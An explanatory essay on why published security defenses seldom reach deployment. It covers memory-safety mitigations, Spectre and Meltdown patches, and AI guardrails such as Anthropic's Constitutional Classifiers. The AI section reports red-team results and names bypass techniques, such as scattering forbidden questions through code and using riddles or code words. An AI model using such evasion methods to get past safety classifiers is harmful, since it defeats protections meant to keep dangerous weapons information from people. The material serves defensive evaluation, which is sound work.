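# Why defenses in AI and hardware security often fail to reach deployment

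## From published defense to deployed defense

Computer security researchers study attacks, which make a system leak data, misbehave or obey an outsider, and defenses, which are meant to prevent, detect or limit attacks. They have published many defenses for ordinary computers and artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but much of this work has had little visible effect on the machines people use. Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013) surveyed one of the field's oldest problems in *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* and found that most of the many defenses researchers had proposed were not used in practice.

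One explanation is that the defenses work but are hard to use because they don't fit into existing software, slow it down, or need hardware that nobody has built. If that is right, better work on turning existing defenses into protection would help more than more papers proposing new ones. Zhang (2026) states this view and responds to it in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*. The dispute is over whether the main bottleneck is deploying existing defenses or inventing new ones.

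Translation is the engineering, integration, manufacture, rollout and upkeep that turn a known defense into maintained protection. Invention is finding a defense that stops the attack, even when attackers know about it and plan around it. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, uses "translation gaps" in a similar sense, to mean whatever hinders putting research results into operational practice. One example is a principle, such as human oversight, that nobody has turned into a procedure an operator can carry out.

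Whether a defense stops an attack depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants and can see and do. Disk encryption protects data from a thief who steals a switched-off laptop, but not from a malicious program running while the owner is logged in. *Security-by-design Securing a compromised system* (Rashid, Belguith and colleagues, 2025) points out that a threat model's assumptions may hold only at one moment, because attackers change faster than large systems such as railways and power systems, which can cost hundreds of millions of pounds or more to alter.

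Deployment, finally, means a defense running in real systems. That sounds simple, and it causes more trouble than the other terms.

### The attacks

Memory-safety bugs are the oldest of these problems. Programs written in C and C++ manage their own memory, and a mistake can let them read or write outside the intended block, or keep using a block after freeing it. Szekeres and colleagues describe the usual attack as a series of steps. The attacker makes a pointer (a stored memory address) invalid and gets the program to write through it. That write replaces another address, which determines what code runs next, giving the attacker control of the program. A defense can stop the attack at any step, which is partly why there are so many defenses.

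Side channels are physical or timing traces, such as power use, that reveal secret data during computation. A program with no bugs can still leak data through power use, because the chip draws slightly different power for different data.

Attacks on AI models work differently. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered in small ways so that a model misclassifies it, such as a photograph of a cat that the model labels a dog after an attacker changes a few pixels. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in data an AI model reads, such as a web page or email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. Model theft is copying a model, either by taking its weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs) or by training an imitation on its answers.

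### The steps in between

A defense passes through roughly five steps on the way from a paper to lasting protection, and different people have to act at each.

| Step | What exists at this point | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A method and measurements in a paper | Researcher |
| Code others can run | A prototype that outsiders can install and test | Researcher |
| Product feature | A supported option in a chip, compiler, operating system, library or AI service | Chip maker, operating-system or library maintainer |
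| On by default | A defense that runs unless someone turns it off | Maintainer, application developer, operator of the system |
| Maintained for years | Fixes, updates and support on new devices | All of the above except, usually, the researcher; users, who install the updates |

Many results never get as far as code that other people can run. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) covers 744 papers that used machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Sixty percent came without code, and 56% of the code that did exist failed to run after up to an hour of setup and debugging. Fewer than one paper in five therefore had code that a stranger could get working within that time. The sample includes both attacks and defenses, so the rate for defenses alone may differ.

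Code that has passed an independent check does better, but much of it is still hard to reuse. Ballon (2026), in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, reports on a test of 97 code packages whose results conference reviewers had already reproduced. About 12% were missing or incomplete, and another 23 packages needed special hardware or software. The testers got 43 running within an hour each and rated 23 of those easy to reuse. Three that had worked during evaluation no longer did four months later. A company can still adopt a defense by writing its own version, but these problems make it harder for anyone outside the team that built it to find out whether it is worth adopting.

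The later steps can take much longer. Control-flow integrity is a defense that checks, before a program jumps to an address held in memory, that the source code allows the destination. *Twenty years later* (Houy and Bartel, 2024) traces it from a 2005 paper to the first version in production compilers (the tools that turn source code into programs) in 2014. For most of that time, the available implementations were too slow. Microsoft added its own form to Windows in 2015, and Android has used one since 2018 in its kernel (the core of the operating system) and some other parts of the system.

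Compilers don't label programs that have this protection, so Houy and Bartel built a tool that looks for the checks in the compiled code. It found them in about 29% of the programs and libraries in Android 13. In Ubuntu and Debian, two widely used versions of Linux, the figure was under 1%, even though standard compilers had included the defense for years. The count gives every file equal weight, and Android's maintainers may well have protected the most exposed ones first.

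Erlingsson (2025), in *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety*, makes the case for translation from examples like this. He names four defenses: control-flow integrity, isolation of the stack (where a program keeps its return addresses), division of the heap (the pool of memory that a program draws on as it runs) into separate regions, and pointers that an attacker cannot forge. Each already runs at scale in some major product, yet their use is "the exception, not the rule". His remedy assigns the work by role:

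- Researchers and standards bodies define protection profiles that a developer can turn on with a single flag.
- Compiler makers support those profiles fully and cut their cost.
- Application developers switch them on and ship the result.

Erlingsson chose defenses that need no special hardware. If a defense does need it, a chip maker has to act years before anyone else can. When a feature is optional, the last step is for the user to find the setting.

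### What counts as deployed

Memory tagging shows how imprecise the word "deployed" can be. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes how each block of memory carries a secret tag and the hardware allows access only to requests with the same tag. A mismatch crashes the program, which is much better than letting an attacker take control of it. Arm, whose processor designs most phones use, published the specification in 2019.

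Google's Pixel 8, released in October 2023, was the first phone on sale that could use memory tagging. Brand (2023), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, turned it on for nearly everything on his own phone and noticed no problems. But the feature was a developer option, and he warned readers that his setup was unsupported. Three years later, *Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google's Android uses tagging for a small part of the system, and only when the user enables Advanced Protection Mode. *MTE configuration*, Google's guidance for device makers, does not require any particular setting and recommends turning tagging off in the kernel on production devices, citing speed and the quality of kernel code.

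The GrapheneOS project, which makes an independent, privacy-focused version of Android, wrote in *Pixel 11 doesn't yet meet the GrapheneOS security standards* that it began using memory tagging across its system within weeks of the Pixel 8's launch. Whether memory tagging was on by default on the same phone therefore depended on which software the owner installed. A defense that ships switched off is available to everyone who has the device, but it is deployed only on the machines where it runs. Any claim of deployment therefore has to say whether the defense is optional, on by default or maintained. The Pixel 11 shows why maintenance matters. It launched in August 2026 without working memory tagging, and owners got it with the December update.

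A defense can be on by default and still not protect every app. The iPhone 17, released in September 2025, keeps memory tagging permanently on for the kernel and more than 70 system processes, but developers of other apps have to opt in.

A defense that one company uses in secret counts as deployed because it protects people, but nobody outside the company would know to include it in a tally of deployed defenses. Zhang cites a review of attacks that copy models stored on users' devices, which reports being "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several of the threats it covers. There may be none, or companies may be keeping them secret. Outsiders also cannot test or copy a secret defense, so it protects only the company's own products.

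Sometimes a weaker defense is deployed instead of a stronger one. *Mitigations*, an account of a 2017 conference panel, describes two versions of control-flow integrity that had reached users by then. Microsoft's coarse-grained version generally allowed a jump to the start of any valid function. Google's fine-grained version also required the function's type to match what the calling code expected, which leaves an attacker far fewer possible targets. For memory tagging, Android's guidance uses an asynchronous mode by default, which reports a bad access after a short delay. Apple rejected that mode because the delay gives an attacker time to act. Stack cookies, random values that reveal when an overflow has overwritten them, are among the most widely deployed defenses, but Szekeres and colleagues rank them among the weakest. These are all real deployments, but counting them as successes for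 the stronger designs would hide the protection that was lost.

### The claim in four premises

With the terms fixed, the translation claim breaks down into four premises:

1. Effective defenses exist.
2. They are largely unused.
3. The cost of translation is what keeps them out.
4. Effort moved from invention to translation would therefore protect more.

Whether an effective defense exists depends on the attack and the threat model, so there may be effective defenses for memory-safety bugs but not for jailbreaks. Evidence against a defense would come from adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense they face. If a defense stops the attacks in its own paper but fails against someone who has read the paper, there is not yet an effective defense to deploy. Evidence for effective defenses would resemble the record Erlingsson cites for Apple's devices, where remote takeovers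 have become rarer since 2019 and the market price of such attacks has risen sharply, in part because of the defenses he describes.

It is hard to establish that a defense is not in use. At the 2017 panel, Thomas Dullien of Google said that control-flow integrity was the only one of the academic proposals to have reached deployment, though *Mitigations* notes that stack cookies arguably began in academia too. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025) gives a more systematic count. It reviewed 289 publications on defenses built on generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of neural networks trained against each other, and found none that showed sustained operation in a real or pilot setting. The review adds that this is an absence of published evidence, and that it may have missed private or classified deployments.

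Inspecting running products would settle more, as Houy and Bartel's scan did for one defense, and a finding of wide use would count against the premise that defenses often fail to reach deployment. Few such studies exist. Becker, Hollick and Classen (2024), in *SoK: On the Effectiveness of Control-Flow Integrity in Practice*, note that the many papers proposing or attacking control-flow integrity schemes paid little attention to the ones users have. Counting papers can also mislead, because if twenty papers offer variants of one idea and a vendor adopts the best, the other nineteen go unused without leaving anyone worse off.

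If the work of turning a published defense into a product is the main obstacle to deployment, the defenses that require the least work should be adopted first. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that this did not happen with trust labels, which mark the data or tools an AI agent handles as trusted or not, so that software can limit what the agent does with them. The survey found eight academic papers on trust labels but no production systems, and the designs that require the least effort from users were adopted no more than the rest. The absence of production systems depends partly on the survey's definition, which excludes labels that users cannot see, such as the internal data labels Salesforce ships. More cases of this kind would weaken the premise, as would cases where companies adopt defenses that require a lot of work once they have a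 reason to, such as Apple's version of memory tagging, which took five years.

The rival explanations to the translation claim are that nobody with the power to deploy a defense gains from doing so, or that the defense isn't good enough. Szekeres and colleagues give four reasons why defenses go unused. Three fit the translation claim: the defenses are slow, they don't work with existing programs, or they depend on compilers or source changes that others cannot get. The fourth, incomplete protection, fits the explanation that the defense isn't good enough.

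The final premise follows from the other three only if effort can move from invention to translation, and an academic who stops designing defenses does not become a chip maker or the maintainer of an operating system. It would count against the premise if well-funded translation projects produced defenses that attackers soon bypassed, or if a new design removed an overhead that years of engineering had failed to reduce. Invention and translation are also hard to separate in practice. When Apple evaluated Arm's original memory tagging as a live defense, it found weaknesses it considered unacceptable, including that the hardware did not check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables. Apple and Arm then worked out a stronger specification, which appeared in 2022, three years before the iPhone that used it. A budget would show all of this work as translation, although part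 of it was invention.

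## The cost in speed, memory and energy

Of the obstacles between a published defense and a running one, slowness is the easiest to measure. Engineers run the same program with and without the defense and calculate the overhead:

overhead = (protected time − unprotected time) ÷ unprotected time

A job that takes 100 seconds unprotected and 110 seconds protected has an overhead of 10%. Overhead in memory, energy or chip area is calculated the same way, and a defense can reduce one kind of overhead by increasing another. Baggy Bounds Checking, one of the defenses that Szekeres and colleagues compare, detects pointers that go outside their block of memory. It pads every block to a power of two, which makes the limits quick to look up, but a 65-byte block then takes up 128 bytes.

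Even a small slowdown matters to anyone who runs many machines. Suppose a company has 100,000 servers, all fully used, and a defense raises the computing time per task by 3%. To do the same work as before, the company needs about 3,000 more servers and the electricity to run them. The same applies to a guardrail (a filter that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI model) that adds 3% to the computing for each request. If the servers are partly idle, the company may not have to buy more, but it still uses more energy.

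An average slowdown can hide much larger slowdowns in particular operations. If a defense doubles the time of one operation in ten and leaves the other nine unchanged, the average overhead is 10%, but a program that mostly performs the slowed operation runs at about half speed. Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, found that on an Intel processor design from 2014, the standard patches for one family of attacks slowed basic operating-system operations by a median of 19%, and by nearly sevenfold in the worst case.

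### The 10% rule

In 2013 Szekeres and colleagues offered the rule of thumb that defenses with an overhead above roughly 10% tend not to be widely adopted in production. They added that some people put the limit at 5%, and cited the rules of a Microsoft security contest as support.

The 10% limit on overhead came from a comparison of 14 defenses. Vendors had deployed four of them: read-only code, non-executable data, stack cookies, and a basic form of address randomization, which moves code and data to unpredictable places in memory. All four had an average overhead of about zero, while the other ten averaged between 5% and 116%. This is weak evidence for a limit of 10%, because the same data fit any limit between zero and 5%. The two groups also differed in compatibility, since seven of the ten undeployed defenses had trouble working with unmodified libraries.

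The best evidence in the comparison comes from a defense that had both a low-overhead and a high-overhead form. On 32-bit Linux, randomizing the addresses of libraries added almost no overhead. Extending this to the main program required compiling it differently, which added 10% on average and up to 26%, and most Linux distributions left it off. Control-flow integrity later fit the rule too. Its original version had an average overhead of about 16%, but by the time two large vendors had shipped versions of it, *Mitigations* described the overhead as generally "low to negligible".

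Szekeres and colleagues took the overhead figures from the developers of each defense, who had used different machines and sometimes different test programs, and warned that the figures were only rough estimates. *Benchmarking Flaws Undermine Security Research*, by van der Kouwe, Heiser and colleagues, examines how far such figures can be trusted. Two people independently checked 50 defense papers, published in 2010 and 2015 at four leading security conferences, for 22 kinds of flaw. In 256 (30%) of the 851 cases where a flaw could have applied, the paper either had it or gave too little information to tell. The average paper had 5.0 flaws, 1.7 of them serious, and only one paper had none. The 2015 papers were no better than the 2010 ones.

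The most common problem, found in 80% of the papers to which it applied, was giving no indication of how much the measurements varied from run to run. The second, found in 69% of the papers to which it applied, was running only part of a standard set of test programs without justifying the choice. Van der Kouwe and colleagues think the missing programs would very likely have raised the average overhead. Another mistake is to treat a drop in throughput (the number of requests served per second) as the overhead. A server that uses 10% of its processor can run a defense in the idle time and show no drop, although every request takes more work. In the fleet example, this mistake would remove the 3,000 extra servers from the estimate.

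Some papers instead overstated their own overheads by averaging them with the arithmetic mean. Overheads are ratios, so the right average is the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n ratios). In the worst case, the reported figure was more than twice the correct one.

*Benchmarking Crimes* (2018), a longer version of the study, mentions that a common explanation for the flaws is pressure on researchers to keep their results below "fairly arbitrary" thresholds such as 5%. It found no evidence of deliberate cheating. Still, if researchers aim for a threshold because they believe vendors use it, the published figures are poor evidence of whether vendors do.

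### Meltdown and Spectre

A much larger test came in 2018, when researchers published Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that exploit speculative execution. A processor's next step often depends on a value that is still on its way from memory. The processor predicts the step from past behavior and continues without waiting, which saves time if the prediction is right. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the discarded work remain in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data.

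The simplest form of Spectre targets code that checks whether a position lies inside a list before reading from it. Behrens describes the steps:

1. The attacker supplies valid positions until the processor has learned to expect the check to pass.
2. The attacker then supplies a position far outside the list. While the processor waits for the list's length to arrive, it guesses that the check will pass and reads whatever is at that position, which may be a secret.
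3. The code uses the secret value to choose an entry in a second list, and the processor loads that entry into the cache.
4. The processor discovers its mistake and undoes the work, but the entry stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times how long each entry takes to read. The fast one reveals the secret.

Meltdown is a more direct attack. Operating systems used to include the kernel's memory in every program's page table, which maps the program's addresses to physical memory. They relied on the processor to refuse access, but vulnerable processors, including Intel's at the time, read the forbidden memory speculatively before raising an error.

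Kernel page-table isolation removes almost all of the kernel from the memory map that is active while a program runs. Linux developers built their version from KAISER, an academic patch that predated the publication of Meltdown. When the program calls the kernel, the operating system switches to a fuller map, then switches back. The overhead comes from this switching. On the two vulnerable processors that Behrens tested, changing the map took about 200 cycles, compared with 40 to 50 for the instruction that enters or leaves the kernel.

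Retpoline protects against another form of Spectre, in which the attacker trains the processor to mispredict the destination of an indirect jump, a jump whose destination the program looks up as it runs. The compiler replaces each indirect jump with a short sequence that makes a function call, overwrites the stored return address with the real destination, and then returns. Processors predict where a return will go from a record of recent calls, so the processor runs a harmless waiting loop, instead of code the attacker chose, until it has read the real address and can go there. On the two processors where Linux used this sequence by default, it added 19 cycles to an 11-cycle jump on one and 28 cycles to a 16-cycle jump on the other.

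Retpoline slowed systems less than the first proposed fix, which needed a slow write to a processor register at every entry to the kernel. Operating-system developers judged that overhead too high.

The overhead of these defenses depends heavily on what the computer is doing. Behrens measured the overhead of the default patches on eight Intel and AMD processor designs released between 2014 and 2021.

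| Workload | Slowdown | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent calls to the operating system | Over 30% on older Intel processors, under 3% on the latest | Switching maps and clearing internal buffers at each call |
| JavaScript in the Firefox browser | About 15% to 25%, with little change between generations | Extra instructions around list and object accesses, and a processor setting |
| Virtual machines | Within about 3% | Relatively few crossings between guest and host |
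| Heavy computing inside one program | Usually within 0.5% | Almost no crossings |

The table shows that whether the 10% rule holds depends on the workload. Szekeres and colleagues used benchmarks that mostly compute, which the patches barely slow, so the rule holds by its original measure. It fails for browsers and busy file servers, where vendors enabled patches by default even though they slowed the work by well over 10%.

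Several factors help explain the fast deployment. A program that could read the kernel's memory could reach every other program's data on the machine, and cloud companies and browser makers depend on isolating code from parties that don't trust each other. No fix with lower overhead existed for processors already in use. The work also fell mostly to a few operating-system, compiler and browser teams, and did not require every application developer to rewrite code. These teams could start from KAISER's design, and Linux could leave page-table isolation off on processors that did not need it.

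### Patches left off or switched off

Vendors did not accept every slowdown. Speculative Store Bypass, an attack published a few months after Spectre, can expose recently written data. The only available fix turns off a processor optimization. Behrens found that it slowed one program by up to 34%, while the default patches slowed the same program by less than 1%. The attack is hard to carry out, so Linux developers enabled the fix only for programs that requested it. At first, Firefox and other programs that used a common sandboxing feature got the fix automatically. Since January 2022, those programs have had to request it specifically.

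Linux's developers made a similar decision about hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two streams of instructions at once. On some Intel processors, full protection against a later family of attacks requires turning it off. Linux leaves it on because its developers considered the remaining risk acceptable given the speed that would be lost. For cloud machines that host several customers, complete protection against these attacks would mean clearing several buffers very often and pausing neighboring cores. *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2022) called the resulting loss of performance unacceptable in realistic conditions. Many vulnerable machines therefore run only a partial defense, chosen because it slows them less.

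In mid-2025 Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, agreed with Intel to drop Spectre protections from the Compute Runtime, which lets programs use Intel graphics chips for general computing. Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance* explains that removing the protections can make this component up to 20% faster, and that the build option affects no other component. Ubuntu's kernel kept its own Spectre patches.

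Those kernel patches were the main reason for the decision. Schneier (2025), in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, quotes the two companies' conclusion that the extra protections "no longer offer enough security impact to justify the current performance tradeoff". Schneier agrees, arguing that these attacks are hard to get working and that attackers have easier options. This reasoning has a weakness, because it covers only known attacks. Tom's Hardware's *Disabling Intel Graphics Security Mitigations boosts compute performance* reports that Canonical accepted that there might be an unknown risk, and that Intel itself uses the faster setting.

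### Processor redesigns

The overhead of operating-system calls fell steeply because Meltdown does not work on new processors, so they don't need page-table isolation. Computer architects had published many designs to block the simplest form of Spectre, but when Behrens wrote in early 2022, still no fast commercial processor had a hardware fix for it.

Two of the best-known designs are Speculative Taint Tracking (STT) and Non-speculative Data Access (NDA). STT marks any value the processor loads on a guess, along with everything calculated from it, and blocks marked values from instructions whose effects an attacker could observe. NDA is stricter and holds back the loaded value until the guess proves right. Neither requires software changes. Earlier papers estimated that such designs reduce the number of instructions completed per clock cycle by 8.4% to 10.7%, and most of this research relied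 on simulators.

Kvalsvik (2025), in *ShadowBinding*, built both designs in enough detail to turn them into circuits, using an open-source processor. The results were much worse:

| Design | Fewer instructions per cycle | Total loss of performance | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| STT, as first proposed | 18.1% | 34.5% | 53% |
| STT, revised by Kvalsvik | 15.5% | 26.8% | 37% |
| NDA | 26.4% | 21.5% | 27% |

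The last column shows the result of the overhead formula. For example, a processor that delivers 65.5% of its former performance takes about 1.53 times as long (1 ÷ 0.655) to finish the same task.

A defense can slow a processor by lengthening its clock cycle, which a count of instructions per cycle does not capture. A fast processor prepares several instructions at once, and if one uses another's result, STT has to work out their marks in order within a single cycle. The more instructions the processor handles together, the longer this chain gets and the slower the clock has to run. NDA has no such chain, so it was faster overall despite completing fewer instructions per cycle. Kvalsvik expects performance losses well over 30% on leading commercial processors even with the better of the two designs, although that figure is extrapolated from smaller processors.

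This matters for the translation claim because anyone relying on the earlier estimates could have listed STT as an effective defense with fairly low overhead that chip makers were failing to adopt. Building it showed that a version with acceptable overhead did not exist yet. Kvalsvik's revision, which moves the marking to a later stage, required as much invention as engineering.

In *dfence*, Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) try to reduce overhead by giving the hardware less to do. They argue that the extensive changes often required by designs like STT have hindered adoption. They instead add a single instruction that stops the processor from passing on the value in one register (a small storage slot inside the processor) until that value is no longer speculative. The programmer or compiler decides which values need the instruction, and a checking tool verifies its placement. In a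 prototype processor running cryptographic code, the average overhead was under 1%. On their benchmarks, the existing software technique had an overhead of up to 9%, and the processor setting that blocks Speculative Store Bypass had an overhead of up to 56%.

Part of that saving comes from focusing on cryptographic code, whose programmers already know which data is secret and write with leaks in mind. Most programs don't label their secret data. Davoli and colleagues expect the instruction to help ordinary programs too, but they leave that evaluation to future work. A chip maker would also have to add the instruction to a commercial processor before anyone could benefit.

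### Cheaper versions of the same idea

Software can also reduce the overhead. Behrens designed an operating-system kernel called Ward, which gives each program its own view of kernel memory that leaves out anything the program must not see. Many calls to the kernel can then skip the slow protective steps because they have no secrets to leak. On an older Intel processor, the standard patches slowed a common command in the version-control tool Git by 24.6%, compared with 11.2% under Ward. However, Ward uses extra memory and required changes throughout a research kernel far smaller than Linux.

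Successive tools for detecting memory errors have reduced the slowdown they cause. Valgrind's Memcheck translates a program as it runs and slows it down about tenfold. AddressSanitizer has the compiler insert a check at each memory access, and Szekeres and colleagues put its slowdown at 73%, which is fine for testing but far too slow for most products. GWP-ASan checks only a small sample of memory allocations. It places each one beside a page the program may not access, so that the processor's ordinary memory protection catches an overflow. It also blocks access to a sampled allocation after the program frees it, which catches later use. Accesses to all other memory run without extra checks, so the overhead is low enough for production.

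GWP-ASan keeps its overhead low by checking only a sample of memory allocations, so it is very good at finding bugs in widely used software but offers almost no protection to the person under attack. Suppose it samples one allocation in 1,000, and a bug affects one allocation on each of 5,000 users' machines. The chance that at least one machine catches the bug is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%, and the developers can then fix it for everyone. But an attacker who exploits the bug once on one machine has a 99.9% chance of avoiding the sample. It is therefore fair to call GWP-ASan a lower-overhead AddressSanitizer only if the purpose is finding bugs.

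### A limit or a price

How much overhead people will accept depends on the threat and on what protection they already have, not on a fixed limit. Browser makers and operating-system developers accepted losses of 15% to 25% to keep websites apart, while Canonical and Intel gave up a protection with similar overhead once the kernel patches had made it less useful. Szekeres and colleagues found in 2013 that the shadow stack, which keeps a second copy of return addresses to detect tampering, was not in use even though its average overhead was only 5%.

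Designers measure a defense's effect on speed, memory and energy, but not how much security it adds. Thomas Dullien, who blogs as halvarflake, wrote in 2020 that most mitigations impose a burden on someone, often justified by vague claims that they make attacks harder. Dullien proposes measuring the benefit before shipping. The designers would state which past bugs the defense should make unexploitable, and an experienced attacker would then spend four to eight weeks trying to exploit them. In Dullien's experience, the defense usually does not live up to its promise.

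Most published defenses protect against bugs that nobody has found yet, so a vendor can measure a defense's overhead but has to guess its benefit. A cutoff such as 10% overhead is a convenient substitute for weighing the two. A defense can also become worth deploying without getting any faster, as page-table isolation did when Meltdown, a working attack, showed what data an unpatched machine would leak.

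## Delay, false alarms and lost accuracy in AI systems

A defense for an AI system adds computing overhead, as other defenses do, but it can also make people wait, refuse harmless requests or make the model less accurate. These problems mostly affect users who aren't attacking anything, so a company may reject a defense because of them even if it needs little extra computing.

### Where the check sits

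A guardrail can check the user's prompt before the model starts, check it while the model works, or check the answer. This choice affects latency (the time one request takes from start to finish) and how long the user waits for the first words. Consider a model that shows its first words after 0.5 seconds and finishes after 4 seconds, with a check that takes 0.3 seconds. Checking the prompt first delays the first words to 0.8 seconds and the finish to 4.3 seconds. Checking the prompt while the model works adds no delay if the check doesn't slow the model. If the system holds the full answer until it has been checked, the user sees nothing for 4.3 seconds.

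| Placement of the check | First words appear | Answer complete |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.5 s | 4.0 s |
| On the prompt, before the model starts | 0.8 s | 4.3 s |
| On the prompt, while the model works | 0.5 s | 4.0 s |
| On the whole answer, after the model finishes | 4.3 s | 4.3 s |

A check that runs before or after the model adds its full 0.3 seconds. If it checks the whole answer, the user also sees nothing for 4.3 seconds instead of reading the answer as it is written. A check that runs in parallel with the model adds no delay here, because it finishes before the first words are ready at 0.5 seconds. If it took 0.9 seconds, the system would have to hold those words back for 0.4 seconds. Running the check in parallel saves time but takes the same amount of computing.

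Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared 13 guardrail setups in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*. SelfDefend, which checks the prompt with a second model while the main model works, added almost no delay. When the same detector could check either the prompt or the answer, checking the answer was slower. Checking the prompt first sometimes saved time during attacks because the main model didn't have to answer blocked prompts.

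Most chat services stream their answers, showing the text as the model produces it. The guardrail must then either hold back each piece of text until it has checked it, or let the text through and cut the answer off if it turns harmful, which can be too late. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) tested a guardrail that scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word). In 1.17% of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the user would have seen harmful text before the guardrail stopped the answer. In a separate test of an earlier version, a mistake in the surrounding software let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the guardrail had flagged the answer.

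Wang and colleagues report extra delay as a difference between average response times, which, like average overhead, can hide the worst cases. Suppose a check takes 0.05 seconds 99% of the time and 3 seconds the other 1%. The average is only 0.08 seconds, but an AI agent may call its model 20 times to finish one task, and the chance of at least one 3-second delay is then 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. The operator also has to decide what happens when a check doesn't finish in time. Letting the request through gives attackers a reason to slow the check down, while refusing it causes a false alarm if the request was harmless.

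### Rare attacks and common false alarms

A false positive is a harmless input or action that a defense treats as an attack. Even a very low false-positive rate can produce more wrong blocks than right ones, because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of which are attacks, and its guardrail catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests:

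- Correct blocks: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- Wrong blocks: 9,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about 9% of the blocked requests are attacks. Catching every attack would add 50 correct blocks a day, while halving the false-positive rate would let through about 5,000 more harmless requests. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.01%, or one harmless request in 10,000.

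The calculation shows why a guardrail can have excellent results in a paper and still be unusable. Whether wrong blocks outweigh missed attacks also depends on how much harm each causes. Refusing a chemistry student's question is a nuisance, whereas helping someone make a nerve agent could kill many people.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers were far too impractical to deploy at first but later became practical enough to use. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get a model to answer most forbidden questions in a field, such as how to make chemical weapons. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model uses the list to generate example conversations, which the developers translate, reword and disguise with known jailbreak techniques. They then train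 one classifier on these examples to check prompts and another to check answers.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to break it, of whom about 183 actively took part. The testers had ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

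But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. At 10 million requests a day, it would refuse about 4.4 million.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. They used a smaller model for the classifiers, greatly expanded the list of harmless topics, and reset the blocking thresholds. In automated tests, this version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

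Both figures have limits. The 0.38-point increase represents only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the classifiers covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. The 23.7% figure is estimated from Anthropic's prices per token and does not measure delay. Prompts in the sample averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600, so nearly all of the overhead came from reading the prompt.

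The best evidence of protection and the best evidence of few added refusals came from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, but the version that increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points faced only automated attacks.

### A cheaper successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write that overhead and refusals made the 2025 system less viable to deploy. They also found that attackers could get past it by scattering a forbidden question through a long piece of code, or by having the model answer in riddles or code words. For example, an answer about "food flavorings" seems harmless if the classifier checks it without the prompt, which defined them as chemical reagents.

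They redesigned the system in three steps:

1. **One classifier for the whole exchange.** It reads the answer together with the prompt, which makes code words easier to catch. This cost 50% more computing than the previous generation.
2. **A cascade.** A classifier about a third of the size screens all traffic and passes roughly 10% of it to the larger one. The small classifier can afford many false positives because it only triggers another check, not a refusal. Together with a newer model and a faster pipeline, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.
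3. **A probe.** A linear probe replaces the small classifier. It takes the activations (the numbers the model computes internally while it works), multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds them up to get a score. If the score is high, the system runs the larger classifier and combines both scores.

The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, which uses Google's open Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as a classifier needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

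Training the probe required a new method. Each training label marks a whole conversation as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token. Ordinary training would push the probe to give a harmless opening a high harm score because some conversations with that opening later turn harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave the most weight to the places where the harm scores were highest. This lets the probe score the opening as harmless without being penalized in training.

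| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Whole-exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The drop in overhead is large and clear, but the gain in protection is less certain. The final system's serious-jailbreak rate is based on a single case in about 198,000 attempts. If the system were no better than the previous generation, testers would have found about four on average, but would still have found one or none roughly 12% of the time by chance. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between rounds.

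Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's rate, reported in 2025 as 0.38%. The drop from the previous generation in the table is about a third, and the cascade without the probe had an even lower refusal rate. The company estimates the total overhead at roughly 1% if the system guarded Claude Opus 4.0. That share would be higher for a cheaper model, since the larger classifier would cost the same to run.

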